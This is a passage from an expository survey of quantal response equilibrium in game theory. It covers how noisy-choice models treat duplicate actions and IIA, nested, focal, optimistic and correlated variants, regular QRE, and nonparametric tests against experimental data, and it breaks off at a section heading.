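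The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In a 2019 experiment by James Bland, most subjects treated the parts of a composite game separately, even where this was not the best choice. But the axioms also imply that λ is the same in every game, which McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber rejected in experiments published in 2000. Real players may be more careful in some games than in others, in which case no single logit QRE describes them all.

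Adding payoffs also needs justification. A person who has just won $1,000 at poker may care less about the next dollar, in which case the games are not unrelated. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that if a person's preferences over the outcome of one game never depend on the outcome of the other, payoffs add on some utility scale. This makes the composite game well defined for such people, but it gives no reason to think that many people have such preferences when the stakes are large.

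Expectation-monotonicity is the more questionable condition. Consider a player who treats the games separately, with independent normal errors in each. Offered 1.01, 1.01 and 2, this player takes only the first two about 5% less often than only the third, although the first two pay 2.02 together and the third pays 2. That breaks expectation-monotonicity in the composite game. It is hard to call this a mistake, because someone who decides about each amount separately never compares the two combinations, and there is little reason to expect the better one to be chosen more often when the totals are nearly equal. Bracketing alone would permit this behaviour, but the proof excludes it by requiring people who choose game by game to rank whole bundles of choices correctly.

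Expectation-monotonicity also rules out Debreu's answer. Suppose each of two identical buses is very slightly better than the car. Debreu would still expect about half of commuters to drive and a quarter to take each bus, so the worst option would be the most popular. Nested responses have the same feature. In matching pennies with player 2 fixed at 50%, nested logit at τ = 0.5 gives each Heads button 29.3% and Tails 41.4%, and making Heads marginally better would not reverse that order. Anyone who thinks duplicates should share a probability has already rejected the condition, so the theorem gives them no new reason to accept logit.

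By contrast, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2024 that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept satisfying another set of three axioms, so a theorist who accepts all three has to give up noise altogether. One of these axioms is that duplicating an action only splits its probability between the copies, and Sandomirskiy and colleagues confirm that logit QRE violates it.

If you accept noisy play and take the list of actions as given, the theorem is still a much better argument for the exponential form than convenience. The argument doesn't depend on risk neutrality. Sandomirskiy and colleagues find that if the monotonicity condition applies only when one action's payoff distribution is better than another's at every threshold, noisy players still follow a logit rule, but may respond to a summary of each distribution other than its average.

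## Equilibrium models that drop IIA

Several models keep logit QRE's assumption that players' beliefs are correct but replace its response rule, so IIA can fail even when beliefs are held fixed. They group similar actions, let precision vary across players, give some actions extra weight, or change how one player's errors depend on each other.

### Attackers and similar targets

In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender spreads a limited number of patrols over many targets, which fixes the probability that each target is protected. The attacker learns these probabilities and then picks a target. Researchers have applied such games to airport security and to patrols against poachers. Usually the defender optimises exactly and the attacker follows the logit rule. The analyst therefore only has to find the defender's best plan, given how the attacker would react to each possible plan, rather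 than solve for mutual responses.

Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, replace the logit attacker with a nested one. A poacher in a large forest may have thousands of places to choose from, and they think it more natural that the poacher settles on a region and then on a spot within it. If target j is in group m, its probability is

P(j) = [Wₘ^τₘ / Σₙ Wₙ^τₙ] × exp(λuⱼ) / Wₘ

where Wₘ is the sum of exp(λu) over the targets in group m. The attacker's expected payoff uⱼ falls as the defender protects target j more heavily. If every τ is 1, this is the logit rule.

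Suppose a forest has ten sites, nine in one valley and one in another, and λ = 0, so patrols don't affect the poacher's choice. Under logit, the poacher visits each site 10% of the time, and a single patrol is equally useful anywhere. With τ = 0.5, the valleys have weights of 3 and 1. The poacher then visits the isolated site 25% of the time and each of the others 8.3%, so a patrol at the isolated site is three times as likely to catch the poacher as a patrol at any other site.

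When τ differs between groups, adding the same amount to every payoff changes the formula's attack probabilities, even though the differences between payoffs stay the same. At λ = 1, adding 1 to every payoff multiplies the weight of a group with τ = 1 by 2.72 but that of a group with τ = 0.5 by only 1.65, so attacks shift towards the first group. The usual nested logit avoids this by dividing utilities by each group's own τ.

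Nesting makes the defender's problem much harder. Against a logit attacker, a change of variables makes the problem convex, so a search can't get stuck at a plan that is only locally best. With groups, the value of protecting one target depends on how well the rest of its group is protected, and the problem is no longer convex. Mai and Sinha's main result is an algorithm that comes within any chosen distance of the best plan. It tests whether some plan achieves a given value for the defender, then raises or lowers that value and tests again. For each test, it divides the patrols among the groups in small steps, and within a group it tries a grid of values for Wₘ. Once Wₘ is fixed, the problem inside the group is convex again. The calculation took about 40 minutes on eight processor cores with 400 targets, and 2.7 hours with 2,500 targets in five groups.

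The evidence that attackers behave this way is much weaker. Mai and Sinha generated random games with nested attackers and found that a defender who planned for logit did significantly worse than one who planned for nesting. This shows how much a defender loses by using the wrong model if attackers follow the nested rule with known groups, but it doesn't test whether they follow that rule. Grouping the sites wrongly could also hurt the defender.

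The idea has an obvious use in computer security, where defenders set up replicas of real systems to mislead intruders. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models the attacker with a logit rule but names nested logit as the immediate next step, because replicas naturally form groups. The paper takes its λ from studies of physical security, so estimating any τ for computer attackers would require new data.

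### Players with different precisions

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, keep the logit rule for each person but let λ vary. Players know how λ is distributed in the population, though not the value for the person they are facing. They therefore respond to average play, in which action a has probability

P(a) = average over λ of [exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b))]

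and u is the expected payoff against the other players' averages. Rogers and colleagues prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium.

Averaging over players with different λ can break IIA, as averaging does in mixed logit. Suppose half the players have λ = 0, so they choose at random, and the other half have a λ so high that they practically always take the best action. Action a is worth 1 and b is worth 0. The random players split evenly and the others take a, so a gets 75% and b gets 25%. If a third action c, also worth 0, is added and the opponents' play is held fixed, the random players split evenly among the three actions while the others stay with a. Action a then gets 66.7% and b gets 16.7%, so the odds of a over b rise from 3 to 4.

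In this example c duplicates b, and the two together get 33% of choices. If everyone had the same λ and the odds against b started at 3 to 1, they would get 40%, so variation in λ weakens the effect of the duplicate. This variation has no effect in Debreu's case, where all the options are equally good, because people with any λ then choose each of the three options a third of the time.

Rogers and colleagues tested the model on 17 games that 74 students at Caltech and UCLA played once each. Four of the games contained duplicate actions. In one, a variant of matching pennies, the row player had two identical Down buttons and the column player had two identical Right buttons. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

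| | Left | Right (two buttons) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 50, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Down (two buttons) | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Row players chose Up 78% of the time, and column players chose Left 71% of the time. The best-fitting logit QRE predicts 51% and 33%, which puts far too much weight on the duplicated actions. Allowing λ to vary doesn't help, since the best-fitting spread in this game is zero. In the other three games with duplicates, allowing λ to vary improves the log-likelihood by at most 0.01.

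Varied precision fails here because most column players chose Left, the worse action. Against row players who choose Up 78% of the time, Left earns 12.2 on average and Right earns 17.8. No mixture of logit players with correct beliefs would choose Left more often than Right.

A *cognitive hierarchy* model, which doesn't assume that players' beliefs are correct, fits better, with 73% for Up and 50% for Left. In this model, some players choose at random, and the others choose the best reply to people who think fewer steps ahead than they do. A column player who thinks one step ahead expects the row player to press each of the three buttons equally often, which makes Left worth 16.7 and Right 13.3. If the row player had only one Down button, this column player would value Left and Right equally. The duplicate button seems to have affected play by changing what column players expected, rather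 than by attracting extra mistakes.

Another game was a version of Barry O'Neill's card game in which the row player had two identical jokers. Row players chose one of them 14% of the time, compared with 36% for the single joker in O'Neill's original experiment. The two experiments had different subjects, so the duplicate may not explain the whole difference, but any increase it caused in the choice of jokers was too small to detect.

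Varied precision improves the fit slightly when one distribution of λ has to fit all 17 games. The log-likelihood rises from −1,192.0 with a common λ to −1,183.0 with λ spread evenly between 0 and 0.24. The gain is statistically significant with one extra parameter, but it is small compared with the common λ's improvement over random guessing, which gives −1,329.0. A version in which players also underestimate each other's precision reaches −1,164.4, so in these games incorrect beliefs improve the fit more than differences in precision do.

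### Actions that stand out

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, start from the observation that people play some actions more often than the payoffs justify. They call such actions *focal*. An action may be focal because it catches the eye, because it carries little risk of regret, or because players consider only part of the menu. In a *focal logit equilibrium*, each focal action gets a bonus δ on top of its expected payoff:

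P(a) = exp(λ(u(a) + δ·f(a))) / Σ_b exp(λ(u(b) + δ·f(b)))

where f is 1 for focal actions and 0 for the others. The bonus multiplies the weight of a focal action by exp(λδ). An equilibrium always exists, by the same argument as for logit QRE, because the focal set and δ are fixed before anyone considers what the others will do.

If the focal set and δ are fixed, the bonus is part of the utility and IIA still holds at fixed beliefs. IIA fails when a new action changes which existing actions are focal. Suppose a target and a competitor are equally good, and adding a decoy that almost nobody plays makes the target focal. If exp(λδ) = 2, the target's share rises from 1/2 to about 2/3, which also violates regularity. The model can therefore produce the attraction effect, which experimenters have also observed in games.

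The main application is to matching pennies games that Goeree and Holt ran. The row player earns 80 cents for Up against Left or Down against Right, and 40 cents otherwise. The column player's payoffs are the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff for Up against Left, to $3.20 in one game and 44 cents in another. In Nash equilibrium the row player still plays Up half the time, because that keeps the column player indifferent. In the experiment, row players chose Up 96% of the time in the first game and 8% in the second.

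Logit QRE predicts the direction of these changes but not their size. With payoffs in units of 10 cents, the column players' choices imply a λ of 0.45 in the $3.20 game and 0.41 in the 44-cent game, while the row players' choices imply 2.84 and 5.09. Kovach and Tserenjigmid treat Up as focal in the $3.20 game and Down as focal in the 44-cent game, and fit both games with one λ and one δ.

| | Observed | Logit QRE | Focal logit |
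|---|---|---|---|
| Up, $3.20 game | 96% | 78.8% | 95.4% |
| Left, $3.20 game | 16% | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Up, 44-cent game | 8% | 34.8% | 7.5% |
| Left, 44-cent game | 80% | 68.2% | 80.8% |

The fit is much better even after a penalty for the extra parameter, but the estimated bonus is large. It is worth 55 cents, more than the column player's 40-cent difference between winning and losing, and it makes a focal action about ten times as likely as a non-focal one with the same payoff.

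A model like this can explain too much if the analyst picks the focal actions after seeing the data. In a game where each player has two actions, a bonus of the right size on the right action reproduces any frequencies, so these games can't refute the model if the focal set and δ may change from game to game. Games with three actions can refute it. If all three actions are worth the same and people play them at three different rates, no focal set fits, because the model allows only two levels of weight.

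Kovach and Tserenjigmid therefore also propose a rule that derives the focal set from the payoffs. The regret of an action is how much more the player could have earned with another action, given what the opponents did. An action is focal if its largest possible regret is no higher than the average largest regret across all the player's actions. In both matching pennies games, the rule selects the focal actions they had assumed.

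In two-by-two games, the focal action is simply the one that earns more against an opponent who plays at random, which is also the action a one-step thinker in the cognitive hierarchy would choose. The bonus may therefore capture the behavior of players who don't anticipate how the opponent will respond to the changed payoff, in which case the good fit would be weak evidence of salience or regret.

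The rule has mixed success elsewhere. In Goeree and Holt's traveler's dilemma, two players name amounts between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named the higher one pays the other a penalty. Most people name about 180 when the penalty is 180 cents and about 300 when it is 5. The focal set also shifts upward when the penalty is smaller, from {180, 181} to all amounts from 240 to 300.

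But in another game, devised by David Kreps, 25% of column players chose the action Left and only 8% chose Middle. Given how the row players behaved, Left lost 46 cents on average and Middle lost about 1 cent. The regret rule makes Middle focal and Left non-focal, so no positive λ can explain why more players chose Left than Middle.

### Optimism about how errors combine

Gui and Taşkesen change the dependence between one player's errors, starting from what players can learn from experience. A shop owner who posts one price each week sees the profit at that price but not what another price would have earned that week. After many weeks, the owner knows how much profit varies at each price, but cannot learn from any experiment whether a good week for one price would also have been good for the others.

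In a *statistical equilibrium of optimistic beliefs*, the distribution of each action's error is fixed, but the player forms a belief about how the errors depend on each other. The player adopts the most favourable belief, which is the one that maximises the expected value of the highest total of payoff plus error. The player then chooses each action with the probability that it has the highest total under this belief.

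For two equally good actions whose errors are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the better error averages 0 if the two errors are always equal, 0.17 if they are independent and 0.25 if they are exact opposites. High errors are wasted when they coincide, so an optimist believes that they are spread out as much as possible. Under this belief an action with probability p wins exactly when its error is in the top fraction p of its own distribution. At the lowest error with which each action can still win, all the actions that have a positive probability have the same total, c. If every error has the distribution function F, then

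P(i) = 1 − F(c − uᵢ)

and c takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The shape of F decides whether IIA holds. With exponential errors, 1 − F falls by the same factor for each extra unit, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(λuᵢ) and both logit and IIA return. This is another route to the logit rule that involves no Gumbel errors. With uniform errors 1 apart from end to end, 1 − F falls in a straight line, and

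P(i) − P(j) = uᵢ − uⱼ

as long as both probabilities are positive. A new action now takes the same number of percentage points from every existing action, whereas under IIA it takes the same percentage of each one's share. An action that is bad enough drops to a probability of exactly zero. The squared penalty on concentrated choice, which also violated IIA, leads to the same kind of rule.

Gui and Taşkesen illustrate this with a train worth 1 and K identical buses worth 0.9 each, while the other player's strategy stays fixed. Under logit with λ = 1, the train's probability is exp(1) / (exp(1) + K·exp(0.9)). With optimistic beliefs and uniform errors, it is (1 + 0.1K) / (K + 1). The last column of the table gives the train's probability when the same uniform errors are independent.

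| Buses | Logit | Uniform errors, optimistic | Uniform errors, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The train keeps at least a tenth of the travelers however many buses there are, which Gui and Taşkesen present as an advantage over logit. But adding duplicate buses still cuts the train's share, from 55% with one bus to 18% with ten. Debreu would expect it to stay at 55%. If the train and the K buses were all equally good, the formula would give the train a share of 1/(K + 1), just as logit does.

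The 10% limit arises because the errors can't exceed 0.5. With very many buses, the best one has a total of almost 1.4, and the train beats this only when its own error is above 0.4, which happens a tenth of the time. Independent uniform errors have the same limit, so optimism isn't the cause. Optimism lowers the train's share a little, because under it the errors of two identical buses are as different as possible, as if people who disliked the red bus were especially likely to love the blue one. To answer Debreu's objection, the errors of the buses would have to be positively correlated.

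The main theorem is that, when each action's error distribution is fixed, the model's equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a modified game in which each player also gets a smooth reward for mixing. This guarantees that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions and lets an analyst use standard methods to find it. The model has been tested only in simulations of the train example and two invented two-by-two games, so there is no evidence yet that people choose this way.

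The missing data alone also don't justify the assumption of optimism. A pessimist with the same data could believe that all the errors are equal, and would then take the action with the highest expected payoff. It also isn't clear why a belief about errors should determine how often people actually choose each action. If people see the errors before choosing, their choices will reflect the actual dependence between the errors. If they don't see the errors and expect the same average error for every action, they have no reason to choose anything except the action with the highest expected payoff.

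### Correlation between players

Nesting and optimistic beliefs both concern the errors of a single player. Actions can also be correlated between players, as when two commuters both take the bus because both saw that it was raining. QRE excludes this correlation, even when one player's errors depend on each other, because it assumes that players randomise independently. The probability of a pair of actions is therefore the product of the two players' choice probabilities.

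Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow such correlation. They build on *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Traffic lights work roughly like this. In the new version, players may forgo a limited gain. If ρ(a, b) is the probability that the mediator recommends a to one player and b to the others, then for every alternative a′

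Σ_b ρ(a, b)·[u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ s(a)

where s(a) is the permitted gain, or *slack*. Many joint distributions may meet these limits, and the model picks the one with the highest entropy. Zhao and colleagues prove that each set of slacks gives exactly one prediction, so the analyst doesn't have to select among several equilibria as in logit QRE.

They compare the two models on twelve two-by-two games with human players. The average misfit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted joint frequencies, falls from 0.0093 to 0.0040. However, this version has four parameters per game, one slack for each player and action, while the joint frequencies in a two-by-two game contain only three independent numbers. With a single slack, which gives the model as many parameters as logit QRE, the misfit is 0.0072. This is still an improvement, but all these figures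 measure fit to the same data the models were fitted to.

Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models. When AI models played each other, the misfit was 0.235, compared with 0.243 for logit QRE. For pairs of a human and an AI, logit QRE fit better, with a misfit of 0.089 compared with 0.100. Zhao and colleagues built these pairs by multiplying the separate choice frequencies of humans and AI models, so the two players' choices were uncorrelated.

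Allowing correlation between players' actions doesn't solve the problem of duplicate actions. With enough slack, the highest-entropy prediction makes every combination of listed actions equally likely. A player with two Heads buttons and one Tails button then plays Heads two thirds of the time.

### Duplicates, salience and free parameters

The table applies the four response rules to a car and two identical buses that are all equally good.

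| | Combined share of the buses | Extra weight for a salient option | What the analyst must add to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested responses | 2^τ / (1 + 2^τ) | No | The groups, and a τ for each |
| Varied precision | 2/3 | No | The spread of λ |
| Focal logit | 2/3, unless the bonus favours the car or the buses | Yes | The focal set, and a δ for each player |
| Optimistic beliefs | 2/3, if all errors have the same distribution | Only through a shift in that option's errors | A distribution for each option's error |

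Only nesting is designed for duplicates, and its success depends on how well the analyst groups the actions. Focal logit can also lower the buses' combined probability to 1/2 if the car alone is focal and exp(λδ) = 2. This is equivalent to lowering each bus's utility by ln 2 after the second bus arrives, and the analyst must again decide beforehand that the buses are duplicates. The regret rule doesn't identify duplicates. In matching pennies with a second Heads button, all three actions have the same largest regret, so all three are focal and focal logit gives the same prediction as logit.

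The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much freedom each model gives the modeler. Varied precision needs only one more parameter if λ has a uniform distribution, and that parameter barely changes the fit in any single game. Focal logit adds at most one parameter per player, but the choice of focal set can matter more than the size of the bonus. Optimistic beliefs with uniform errors need only a single width parameter, but the choice of uniform rather than exponential errors determines whether IIA fails.

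The matching pennies game with duplicated buttons is a harder test than the buses because people actually played it. Column players chose Left 71% of the time, although it was worth less than Right given what the row players did. The usual nested logit, with the two Right buttons in one group, would put Left below 50% for any λ and τ. Mai and Sinha's version can put it higher if the two groups have different values of τ, but only because their formula lets the overall level of the payoffs affect the choice between groups. Varied precision, or optimistic beliefs with the same error distribution for every action, would put it below a third. Focal logit can reach 71% if the analyst declares Left focal, but there is no reason to do so under the regret rule, since Left and Right have the same largest regret. If the column players chose Left because they counted the row player's buttons, their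 beliefs were mistaken, and a new response rule can't correct that.

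## What noisy equilibrium predicts when the error distribution is left open

In the matching pennies game with duplicated buttons, column players chose Left 71% of the time, although Left was worth 12.2 and each Right button 17.8. A QRE can fit those choices exactly if the analyst may pick any error distributions. Suppose the errors on the Right buttons are negligible, and the error on Left is 6 with probability 0.71 and −14.7 otherwise. This error averages zero, and column players choose Left whenever it is positive, which is 71% of the time. Similarly, an error on Up of −26 with probability 0.22 and 7.3 otherwise makes row players choose Up 78% of the time, as observed. Each side is responding to the other's actual choice probabilities, so the observed play is a QRE.

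### How free errors fit any behaviour

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, in every finite game where players move simultaneously, some error distribution can produce any choice probabilities that are all above zero. This holds even though equilibrium requires correct beliefs, because the observed frequencies determine each action's expected payoff. The analyst can then treat each player's choice as a separate single-person problem and look for errors that produce that player's frequencies.

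Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate the proof with one person choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose we want this person to take the worse option 90% of the time. There are two ways to do it:

- *Independent errors with different distributions.* The better option has no error. The worse option's error is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. It averages zero, and the worse option wins 90% of the time.
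- *Identically distributed errors that depend on each other.* The better option's error is uniform between −10 and 10. The worse option's error is always 2 higher, except that if this would take it above 10, we subtract 20. Both errors are then uniform between −10 and 10, and the worse option still wins 90% of the time.

With more than two actions, in the version with independent errors, we put the actions in order and give each one much larger errors than the next. The first action is chosen whenever its error is positive, so we set the probability of a positive error to that action's observed frequency. If its error is negative, the second action is chosen whenever its own error is positive, and so on.

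So QRE remains unfalsifiable in a single game if we require errors to average zero, even if we also require them to be either independent across actions or identically distributed. Requiring smooth distributions doesn't help, because narrow bell curves can replace the isolated values, and collecting more rounds of the same game doesn't help either. QRE does rule out some behaviour if we require both independence and identical distributions, or if we fix each action's whole distribution in advance, as in the model of optimistic beliefs. For example, if the uniform errors had to span 5 units instead of 20, the worse option could be chosen at most 80% of the time.

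Haile and colleagues use the theorem to criticize the habit of treating a close fit as evidence for QRE, not to object to QRE itself. Logit QRE has only one free parameter, so a close fit can be informative, but how informative depends on the game. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's games with three actions per player, logit QRE predicts that players almost never use one bad action, unless the precision parameter λ is very low. Depending on λ, it allows almost any split between the other two, as long as the better one gets at least half. A good fit in that game therefore confirms little more than that players avoid the bad action and prefer the better of the other two.

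### Regular QRE

Goeree and colleagues reply that no one had errors like these in mind. Applications had nearly always assumed i.i.d. errors, which guarantee that players choose better actions more often. *Interchangeable* errors, a weaker condition, also guarantee this. Errors are interchangeable if swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Normal errors with equal variances and equal correlations meet this condition, but the errors in nested logit do not.

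Without interchangeability, even ordinary-looking errors can reverse the order. Goeree and colleagues take three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal errors whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The worst option then wins about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. (Their paper puts the worst option at about one half, which would need a far larger variance.)

They also propose dropping errors altogether and placing conditions directly on the quantal response function. A *regular* QRE is one whose response functions satisfy four axioms:

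- *Interiority*: every action has a positive probability.
- *Continuity*: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- *Responsiveness*: raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- *Monotonicity*: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

Monotonicity alone restricts behaviour in a single game. In one version of matching pennies, the row player gets X for Up against Left, 1 for Down against Right, and −1 otherwise. The column player gets 1 when the choices don't match and −1 when they do. When X is 9, Up is the better action if the column player chooses Left more than 1/6 of the time, and Left is the better action if the row player chooses Up less than half the time. Monotonicity then holds for both players only if Up has a probability of at least 1/2 and Left has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. This region covers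 a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities. When X is 0, Up must have a probability of at most 1/2 and Left a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. The two regions touch only where both players randomise evenly, so monotonicity predicts that play shifts from one region to the other even if the errors differ between the games.

Responsiveness adds that, for a fixed response function, the row player chooses Up more often as X rises, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change.

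By the same reasoning, regular QRE is consistent with the data from both matching pennies games that logit QRE fitted badly and focal logit fitted well. When Up against Left paid $3.20, regular QRE requires Left to be played between 12.5% and 50% of the time and Up at least 50%. The observed frequencies were 16% and 96%. When it paid 44 cents, regular QRE requires Left to be played between 50% and 91% of the time and Up at most 50%. The observed frequencies were 80% and 8%.

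One error distribution for row players and another for column players can even fit both games at once. Row players chose the better action 96% of the time in the first game, where the gap was 11.2 cents, and 92% of the time in the second, where it was 4.8 cents. Column players faced gaps of 36.8 and 33.6 cents and chose the better action 84% and 80% of the time. In both roles, players chose the better action more often when the gap was larger, which is all that a symmetric distribution requires. The row players' distribution cannot be logistic, because a logistic curve that gives 92% at 4.8 cents gives 99.7% at 11.2 cents. These games are therefore much stronger evidence against logit with a common λ than against noisy equilibrium. It is still odd that row players were so much more sensitive to small gaps than column players.

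Other games do count against regular QRE. Column players chose worse actions more often than better ones both in the game with duplicated buttons and in Kreps's game, although Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of people doing this. If players' beliefs are correct, no response function that satisfies monotonicity can explain either result, apart from sampling error.

### The paradox of monotone structural QRE

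A *structural* QRE assumes that players add random errors to payoffs, and regular QRE drops that assumption. Goeree and colleagues showed that both approaches allow the same outcomes in their matching pennies game when the errors must respect monotonicity. They left open whether this holds in general.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, show that once one player has three actions, additive errors that always produce monotone behaviour (better actions are chosen more often) cannot generate all monotone behaviour. In one of their games, player 2 has a clearly better action and a clearly worse one. Player 1 gets 5 from every action if player 2 chooses the better one. If player 2 chooses the worse one, player 1 gets 1 from action a, 2 from b and 4 from c. If player 2 errs 1% of the time, b is worth 0.01 more than a, and c is worth 0.02 more than b. Choice probabilities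 of 3% for a, 35% for b and 62% for c respect this order, but such errors cannot generate them because the probability of b can never exceed 1/3.

Under logit, the odds of c against b exceed the odds of b against a, because the gap between c and b is twice the gap between b and a. P(b)² is therefore less than P(a) × P(c), so P(b) is below the average of P(a) and P(c), and thus below 1/3.

The bound might look like a by-product of the Gumbel distribution, but it holds for all interchangeable errors. Take any three error values, low, medium and high. Interchangeability makes all six ways of assigning them to a, b and c equally likely. Action c wins in the two cases where it gets the high error. If a gets the high error and b the low one, c again has a higher total than b. That leaves three cases in which b could win:

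- b gets the high error and a the medium one.
- b gets the high error and c the medium one.
- a gets the high error and b the medium one.

Action b can't win in both of the last two cases. If b beats a in the last case, its payoff advantage over a exceeds the difference between the high and medium errors. But c's advantage over b is larger than b's over a, so c beats b in the other case, where b has the high error and c the medium one. So b wins in at most two of the six cases.

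Velez and Brown extend the bound to any additive errors that guarantee monotone behaviour, whether or not the errors are interchangeable. They call the result a paradox because analysts who impose monotonicity on additive errors also impose restrictions they never chose. Regular QRE, by contrast, can come arbitrarily close to the behaviour these restrictions exclude.

Whether this is a defect depends on how people play. Velez and Brown note that in second-price auctions, bidders often fail to use their dominant strategy when the loss is small, so careless play by player 1 is plausible. They don't report an experiment in which people chose the middle action more than a third of the time. If experimenters found that people never do, the restriction would count in favour of additive errors.

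### Holding the errors fixed across games

Haile and colleagues suggest that the analyst can also obtain predictions without specifying the error distribution, by requiring it to stay the same across several games. This assumption is called *invariance*.

One version of this changes the menu. Adding an action usually shifts the expected payoffs of the others, but Haile and colleagues avoid this by using games in which player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move before responding. Player 2's response to each move doesn't depend on player 1's other options, so each move keeps its expected payoff when the menu grows. Player 1's choices must then obey regularity and several stronger conditions. For example, if player 1 chooses action c 80% of the time when the only alternative is a, and 80% of the time when the only alternative is b, player 1 must choose c at least 60% of the time when all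 three are available. This is because c fails to be best only when it loses to a or b, and each of these happens 20% of the time. Such games could test random utility in strategic settings without assuming IIA or any particular shape for the error distribution.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, keep the menu fixed and change the payoffs. With two actions, invariance implies that an action's probability can't fall when its advantage in expected payoff rises. The generalisation to more actions is called *cyclic monotonicity*. For two games it requires

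Σⱼ (uⱼ′ − uⱼ) × (pⱼ′ − pⱼ) ≥ 0

where uⱼ and pⱼ are action j's expected payoff and probability in one game, and uⱼ′ and pⱼ′ are those in the other. Broadly, probability has to move towards the actions whose payoffs have improved most.

The condition holds because a player in the second game could ignore the new payoffs and take, for each draw of the errors, the action they would have taken in the first game. Their average total of payoff plus error would then differ from the first game's by Σ pⱼ(uⱼ′ − uⱼ). Choosing the action with the highest total under the new payoffs must give an average at least as high. The same argument applies with the games swapped, and adding the two inequalities gives the condition. For a longer sequence of games that returns to its starting point, adding the inequalities from each step gives one inequality for the whole cycle.

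Melo and colleagues tested this with 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played four variants of O'Neill's card game. Each player had three cards, and only the row player's payoffs differed across the variants. When the researchers pooled all the subjects, they rejected QRE, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from row players.

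The pooled frequencies for two of the games show what went wrong. The expected payoffs here follow from the column players' actual choices.

| Row player's card | Expected payoff, game 3 | Chosen, game 3 | Expected payoff, game 4 | Chosen, game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 34.0% | 17.8 | 47.3% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 46.4% | 19.7 | 22.0% |
| Joker | 18.4 | 19.6% | 17.3 | 30.7% |

From game 3 to game 4, card 2 lost the least and became the best card, but its share fell by more than half. The sum in the condition is −0.39 when it should be at least zero. No fixed error distribution can produce this pattern, whatever its shape and however correlated the errors are. Sampling error could explain a single violation, so Melo and colleagues test all the inequalities together.

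When they tested each subject separately, they rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. These tests used each subject's own play in the opposite role as that subject's beliefs about opponents. When they used the opponents' actual play instead, they rejected QRE for 7 subjects as row players and 16 as column players. They conclude that QRE is more plausible once subjects are allowed to differ.

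That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Differences in errors across people can't explain the pooled rejection if the same people play every game and hold the same beliefs. The condition is linear in the choice probabilities, so if every person satisfies it, their average does too. The mix of people changed somewhat, since only one of the three sessions included game 4. Many of the individual tests also probably failed to reject because they had little data. In two sessions each subject saw only two of the games, for 20 rounds each, which gives a single inequality per role. On average, subjects violated 42% of their inequalities, whereas choices unrelated to payoffs would violate about half of those that compare two games.

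### Letting utility vary as well

The test by Melo and colleagues assumes that utility equals money, although they found much the same results with various degrees of risk aversion. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) leave both the utility function and the error distribution unspecified. They allow the errors to be correlated across actions, have unequal spreads, and favour one action systematically, but they still assume invariance.

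Their method first holds a player's own payoffs fixed and changes only the opponent's, which shifts the opponent's choice probability. The difference in expected utility between the player's two actions is linear in that probability, whatever the utility function, so the player's choices trace out the shape of the error distribution as the probability changes. The analyst then changes the player's own payoffs and repeats the procedure. If the player follows a quantal response function with fixed errors, the shape must be the same.

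Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 100 participants in Vienna, who each played 200 matching pennies games with different payoffs. The first player received m₁ if both chose their first action, 16 if both chose their second, and 8 otherwise. The second player's payoffs had a similar structure, with m₂ in place of m₁. Both m₁ and m₂ ranged from 10 to 48. The table gives the test statistic for the pooled data. Values above 12.6 reject QRE at the 5% level.

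| | Logistic error difference | Unspecified errors |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equals money | 245.7 | 94.7 |
| Unspecified utility | 181.5 | 93.8 |

QRE fails in all four versions, but by much less when the error distribution is left unspecified. Relaxing the restrictions on the utility function as well then hardly matters. The versions with unspecified errors also achieve more than 90% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over random guessing, so they are rejected partly because a sample of 20,000 choices is large enough to reveal small misfits.

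The estimated difference between the errors is clearly not logistic. Very small and very large differences are more common than under logit, and moderate ones are rarer. Participants also overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3. I.i.d. errors can't produce this bias, because they have the same distribution for both actions. A regular response function can't produce it either, because it gives equally good actions equal probabilities.

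The researchers rejected quantal response for 70% of participants when they assumed logit and money utility, for about half when they relaxed either assumption, and for 30% when they relaxed both. In their simulations with 200 choices per player, the test wrongly rejected quantal response for 8% to 13% of players who followed it. The 30% rejection rate is well above this, so some participants probably departed from quantal response altogether. For many of the others, an analyst who assumed logit would have rejected QRE because of a wrong assumption about the shape of the errors.

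### More sellers, higher or lower prices

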